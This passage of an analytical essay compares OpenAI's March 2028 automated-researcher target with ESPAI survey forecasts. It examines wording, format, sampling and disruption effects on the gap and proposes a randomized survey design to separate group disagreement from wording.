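The raw gap between the two dates exaggerates the disagreement because they are for different events. Machines that can do every task can also carry out research projects, so a consistent forecaster must date OpenAI's milestone no later than the all-tasks milestone, and may date it much earlier. One person could accept March 2028 for the first and 2042 for the second. But using the survey's own dates for AI research instead doesn't narrow the gap.

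| Event in the survey | 50% year | Years after OpenAI's target |
|---|---|---|
| Run a machine learning study and write a paper | 2042 (2023 survey) | 14 |
| Every task | 2042 (2024 survey) | 14 |
| The job of AI researcher | about 2053 (estimate) | about 25 |
| Every job | 2098 (2024 survey) | 70 |

The estimate for the job starts from a rough reading of 2060 in the 2023 survey, a wait of 37 years. It then shortens that wait by a fifth to a quarter, which is how much the waits for all jobs and all tasks shrank by 2024.

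OpenAI's chief scientist described a system that completes larger research projects on its own. ESPAI's paper-writing task comes closest to that description, although ESPAI gives the machine its research question and OpenAI may not. The name "AI researcher" better fits the job in the survey, and using that job instead widens the gap between the survey's date and OpenAI's from 14 years to about 25. Going from all tasks to all jobs moves the survey's date by 56 years, four times the 14-year gap.

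OpenAI has not published its chance of meeting the target, so it is unclear which point on the survey's curve to compare with March 2028. In 2023 the all-tasks waits were 4 years to 10% and 24 to 50%, with 8 to 20% and 87 to 80% in the rerun by Adamczewski. By 2024 the wait until 50% had fallen to 18 years, three quarters of the earlier figure. If the other waits shrank in proportion, the comparison looks like this:

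| OpenAI's own chance of meeting its target (assumed) | Year in which the survey gives all tasks the same chance | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2027 | −1 year |
| 20% | 2030 | 2 years |
| 50% | 2042 | 14 years |
| 80% | 2089 | 61 years |

The raw gap is too large if OpenAI set an ambitious target that it will probably miss, and too small if the target is a safe one. Altman warned that OpenAI might fail, which suggests that the target isn't safe.

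Comparing probabilities for the same date avoids relying on the distant end of the forecast curve. With the same scaling, surveyed researchers put the chance for all tasks at roughly 11% by March 2028. If the survey question and OpenAI's goal described the same event, an OpenAI manager who privately gave that goal an 11% chance would be no more optimistic than the average respondent.

The answer format probably makes the raw gap too large as well. OpenAI named a year, whereas the survey's date combines people who named years with people who named probabilities. Applying the 2023 ratios (17 and 34 years, against 24 combined) to the 2024 wait gives

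18 · 17/24 ≈ 13 years for people who named years

18 · 34/24 ≈ 26 years for people who named probabilities

The dates are then about 2037 and 2050. The gap between OpenAI's date and that of people who answered in the same way is 9 years. The 17-year difference between the formats in 2023 was larger than the raw gap.

The assumed conditions have the opposite effect. All-tasks respondents assume that no major disruption holds up science, whereas a war, a chip shortage or a new law could keep OpenAI from meeting its target. Suppose, for illustration, that each year there is a 1% chance of a disruption that ends AI research for good, and that the all-tasks forecast is an exponential curve that reaches 50% after 18 years. The chance that machines reach the milestone before any such disruption then passes 50% after about 20.5 years, so dropping the assumption would add about two and a half years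 to the gap. The survey question also covers only feasibility, whereas OpenAI needs a working system, which could add a little more.

Respondents answered in December 2024, before the models of 2025 and 2026 came out. OpenAI announced its target in October 2025 and repeated it in September 2026. Between the last two surveys, which were 14 months apart, the all-tasks date moved five years earlier. At that pace it would have reached about 2038 by October 2025 and 2034 or 2035 by September 2026. But between 2016 and 2022 the date moved by only a year, and at that pace it would still be about 2042. Repeating the survey would probably narrow the gap between the respondents' date and OpenAI's, by anything from a few months to more than seven years.

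A newer poll gives much earlier dates than ESPAI, but the two aren't directly comparable. Playtech reports that in Cybernews's October 2026 poll of 103 researchers, 22.3% said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. So about 47% thought AGI would exist by October 2028, and 66% by October 2031. However, Cybernews asked about a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, which leaves out physical work and cost. Its percentages are also shares of respondents, not probabilities.

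Some of these corrections can be combined. An early reading uses the people who named years, whose wait is 13 years, and assumes that OpenAI gives its target a 20% chance. The matching survey date is about a third of the way through that wait, in early 2029, one year after the target. A late reading uses the job of AI researcher, an even chance, and the people who named probabilities. The wait of about 29 years becomes 29 · 34/24 ≈ 41 years, which gives 2065, or 37 years after the target. Both readings use the same survey and target, so the raw gap of 14 years cannot measure how far the two groups disagree.

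### Why the groups may still disagree

A bathroom scale that is wrong by ten kilos doesn't show that two people weigh the same. Similarly, a large wording effect makes it harder to see a disagreement without showing that there is none. If *g* is the difference between the groups and *m* is the effect of all the mismatches, then

14 = *g* + *m*

If the mismatches account for 12 years of the gap, *m* is 12 and the groups disagree by 2 years. If matching the wording would widen the gap to 25 years, *m* is −11.

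Groups can differ by a lot even when the wording is the same or nearly the same. The American public and AI researchers were 34 years apart on almost the same definition. Within ESPAI, Grace and colleagues found in 2023 that people with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected the all-tasks milestone 11 years earlier than everyone else. Employees of AI companies differ from academics in their work, their access to unreleased models and their reasons for taking the job, so a difference of several years that isn't due to wording would not be surprising.

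The comparison also sets one company's date against the average of a group with very mixed views. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when the all-tasks milestone would arrive, 46% said a moderate amount and 10% said a lot. Some surveyed researchers presumably find March 2028 reasonable, and some OpenAI employees may not. So even a well-measured difference between the two groups' averages would be a poor guide to any one person's views.

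### How many insiders the survey reaches

After the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, the largest difference they found. If, hypothetically, 30% of non-respondents worked in industry, about 18% of respondents did. At the survey's overall response rate of 15%, about 10% of the invited people in industry would have answered, compared with 17% of everyone else.

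"Industry" also includes start-ups and large technology firms that don't build the most capable models, and the published figures don't separate these companies from OpenAI or Anthropic.

According to Portfolio, the 2024 survey team thinks researchers at frontier companies are probably underrepresented, because these companies publish less and less at the venues from which the survey draws its names. This is a different problem from a low response rate. The 61% comes from comparing people who received an invitation, but someone whose employer keeps their work secret never receives one. The analysts could give more weight to the frontier researchers who answered, but those people still publish and may have different views from colleagues on secret projects.

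However, the missing insiders can't explain why the survey's date is so much later than OpenAI's. Take an extreme case in which they would have made up a tenth of the sample, and all of them were certain that machines could do every task by 2028. The combined forecast would then reach one half when

0.9 · *F*(*t*) + 0.1 = 0.5

where *F* is the forecast of the people who did answer. This happens when *F* is about 44%. On a straight line between 20% in 2030 and 50% in 2042, that is about 2040. A tenth of the sample with the most extreme view possible would move the published date by only two years.

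The survey includes too few lab insiders to give a useful estimate of their own date. If 3% of the 1,580 people in the 2024 analysis worked at frontier companies, that would be 47 people. If the same share as in 2023 received the all-tasks question, about 29 of them answered it, or about 15 in each format. One or two unusual answers could then shift the group's date by years.

### When both groups get the same question

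Grace and colleagues compare academia and industry, but the figures they published for that comparison concern how good or bad advanced AI will be. They asked respondents to assume that machines eventually reach the all-tasks milestone, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity.

| Outcome | Median, industry | Median, academia |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 12.75% | 10% |
| On balance good | 30% | 25% |
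| More or less neutral | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 15% | 15% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 5% |

Industry respondents were slightly more hopeful, but both groups gave a median of 5% for the worst outcome and for the separate questions about human extinction. These answers are not evidence about dates, because two people can expect the same effects from a technology and still disagree by 30 years about when it will arrive. The paper does not report the number of people in either group.

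Grace and colleagues don't report separate dates for academia and industry. They tested whether respondents' demographics, including which of the two they worked in, were related to their forecasts, and found no significant relationship for most of them. The only exception they name for timing is the region of undergraduate study. This is mild evidence against a very large difference between academia and industry. But the team's charts on seniority, which also rely on information the team looked up about respondents, contain only 208 and 229 people. If the test on employers was similar in size, and 18% of those people worked in industry, it compared about 40 people with about 190 and could easily have missed a difference of a third in the typical predicted wait.

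The panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute is a better place to look, because everyone on it receives the same wording in the same weeks. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published these medians:

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists, assuming this happens before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 | – |
| AI succeeds at 80% of software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

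Experts and superforecasters differ by two or three years on these questions, much less than the differences caused by wording in ESPAI. The superforecasters gave the earlier dates. In METR's pilot survey, however, superforecasters thought a dramatic speed-up in progress was less likely than AI forecasting experts did, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Even when both groups answer the same question, the choice of question can therefore affect which group looks more optimistic.

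The institute's post on these forecasts gives one figure for all experts, so neither row compares companies with universities. The panel's full report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), has an appendix of results for each question. Comparing frontier-company employees with academics on those questions would show more about their disagreement than any company's target, if the comparison gave the size of both groups.

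Portfolio reports that the panel's median expert expects much less progress than the leaders of the top AI companies do. This is evidence of a disagreement only if the leaders answered the same questions as the panel, and Portfolio does not claim that they did. If the comparison relies on the leaders' public statements, it has the same difficulties as the comparison with OpenAI's target.

Interviewers have asked both groups the same questions, but have spoken to very few people. Field and colleagues did not ask for dates in their interviews, and the two earlier studies they describe were even smaller. Owen interviewed 8 researchers about the tasks involved in AI research and when AI would be able to do them. Leibowich and colleagues discussed with 5 researchers what would limit progress if AI research were already fully automated. Neither sample is large enough to estimate a difference between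 employers.

### A study that would separate people from wording

The simplest useful study would survey two groups using two wordings. One group would be technical staff at frontier companies, chosen by employer rather than by publications, and the other would be academics who work on similar models. A random half of each group would estimate how many years it will take to reach an even chance that the job of AI researcher is fully automatable, as ESPAI defines it. The other half would make the same estimate for a system that completes larger research projects on its own, which is how OpenAI describes its goal. Everyone would read the same assumption about disruption and answer within the same two weeks.

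The analysis would fit the equation

log(years) = *a* + *b*·group + *c*·wording + *d*·group×wording

Here, group is 0 for academics and 1 for company staff, and wording is 0 for the job and 1 for the projects. The logarithm turns ratios into differences, so halving a wait counts the same whether it falls from 60 years to 30 or from 10 to 5. This suits forecasts like those for tasks and jobs, where the gaps grow with the length of the wait.

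The number *a* is the natural logarithm of the academics' typical wait for the job, so a wait of 30 years gives *a* = log 30 ≈ 3.40. The number *b* is the difference between company staff and academics when both read the job wording, and *c* is the effect of switching academics from the job to the projects. The number *d* is how much more or less the switch affects company staff than academics. If *d* is zero, the new wording multiplies both groups' waits by the same factor.

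The next table contains four invented sets of results, with all waits in years.

| What matters | Academics, job | Academics, projects | Company staff, job | Company staff, projects | *b* | *c* | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the wording | 30 | 6 | 30 | 6 | 0 | −1.61 | 0 |
| Only the group | 30 | 30 | 6 | 6 | −1.61 | 0 | 0 |
| Both, separately | 30 | 12 | 15 | 6 | −0.69 | −0.92 | 0 |
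| The wording, but more for company staff | 30 | 12 | 30 | 6 | 0 | −0.92 | −0.69 |

In every row, academics asked about the job say 30 years and company staff asked about projects say 6. Those two numbers alone can't distinguish the four cases, and they are roughly all a reader has when comparing ESPAI with a company's statement. The other two cells, for academics asked about projects and company staff asked about the job, show how the cases differ.

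In the third row, the equation splits the gap into two factors. Company staff expect any given event in half the time academics do (*b* = log ½ ≈ −0.69), and both groups expect the projects in two fifths of the time they expect for the job (*c* = log 0.4 ≈ −0.92). Multiplied together, the factors give one fifth, which reduces the academics' 30 years for the job to company staff's 6 years for the projects. In the last row, company staff agree with academics about the job but expect the projects twice as soon. The two groups then disagree about how close AI is to doing the projects, and company staff believe that much of the job remains after that.

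Because assignment is random, *c* and *d* measure effects of the wording. Nobody can assign people to employers at random, so *b* would show whether the groups disagree about the job, but not why. For example, the groups might have studied in different regions. Where respondents studied affects the dates they give in ESPAI, so the questionnaire would need to ask about it.

The analysis would also have to handle answers of "never" and "already". ESPAI substitutes 100 million years for "never", and the natural logarithm of that number is 18.4. If one person in a hundred gave that answer and the rest said 30 years, averaging the logarithms would make the typical wait about 16% longer. "Already" means zero years, which has no logarithm, and the Cybernews poll suggests that it could be a common answer for loosely defined milestones. Comparing medians avoids both problems as long as each answer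 makes up well under half of the responses in every cell.

The interaction *d* needs the most respondents because its estimate combines the errors of all four cells. With *n* people in each cell and answers that spread by *s* on the logarithmic scale, the standard errors are about

*s* · √(2/*n*) for *b* and 2*s*/√*n* for *d*

Suppose *s* is 1, so about two thirds of answers lie between 0.4 and 2.7 times the typical wait. With 25 people per cell, the 95% interval for *d* would extend about 0.78 to either side, which is too wide to distinguish the last row's −0.69 from zero. With 100 per cell, it would extend about 0.39, which is narrow enough.

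That would require answers from 200 frontier-company employees. At the 2024 ESPAI's response rate of 10%, the researchers would have to invite about 2,000. The companies could help by circulating the survey, but an outside organisation should collect the answers anonymously, because employees may hesitate to contradict their employer's public target. For the same reason, the question should use OpenAI's description without naming OpenAI or mentioning March 2028.

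AI Impacts could do the academic half without any company's cooperation by giving OpenAI's description to a random subset of the next ESPAI sample. This would measure *c* but not *b* or *d*. Measuring *c* would give a surveyed date for OpenAI's event, instead of the range from 2042 to about 2053 that the current questions suggest.
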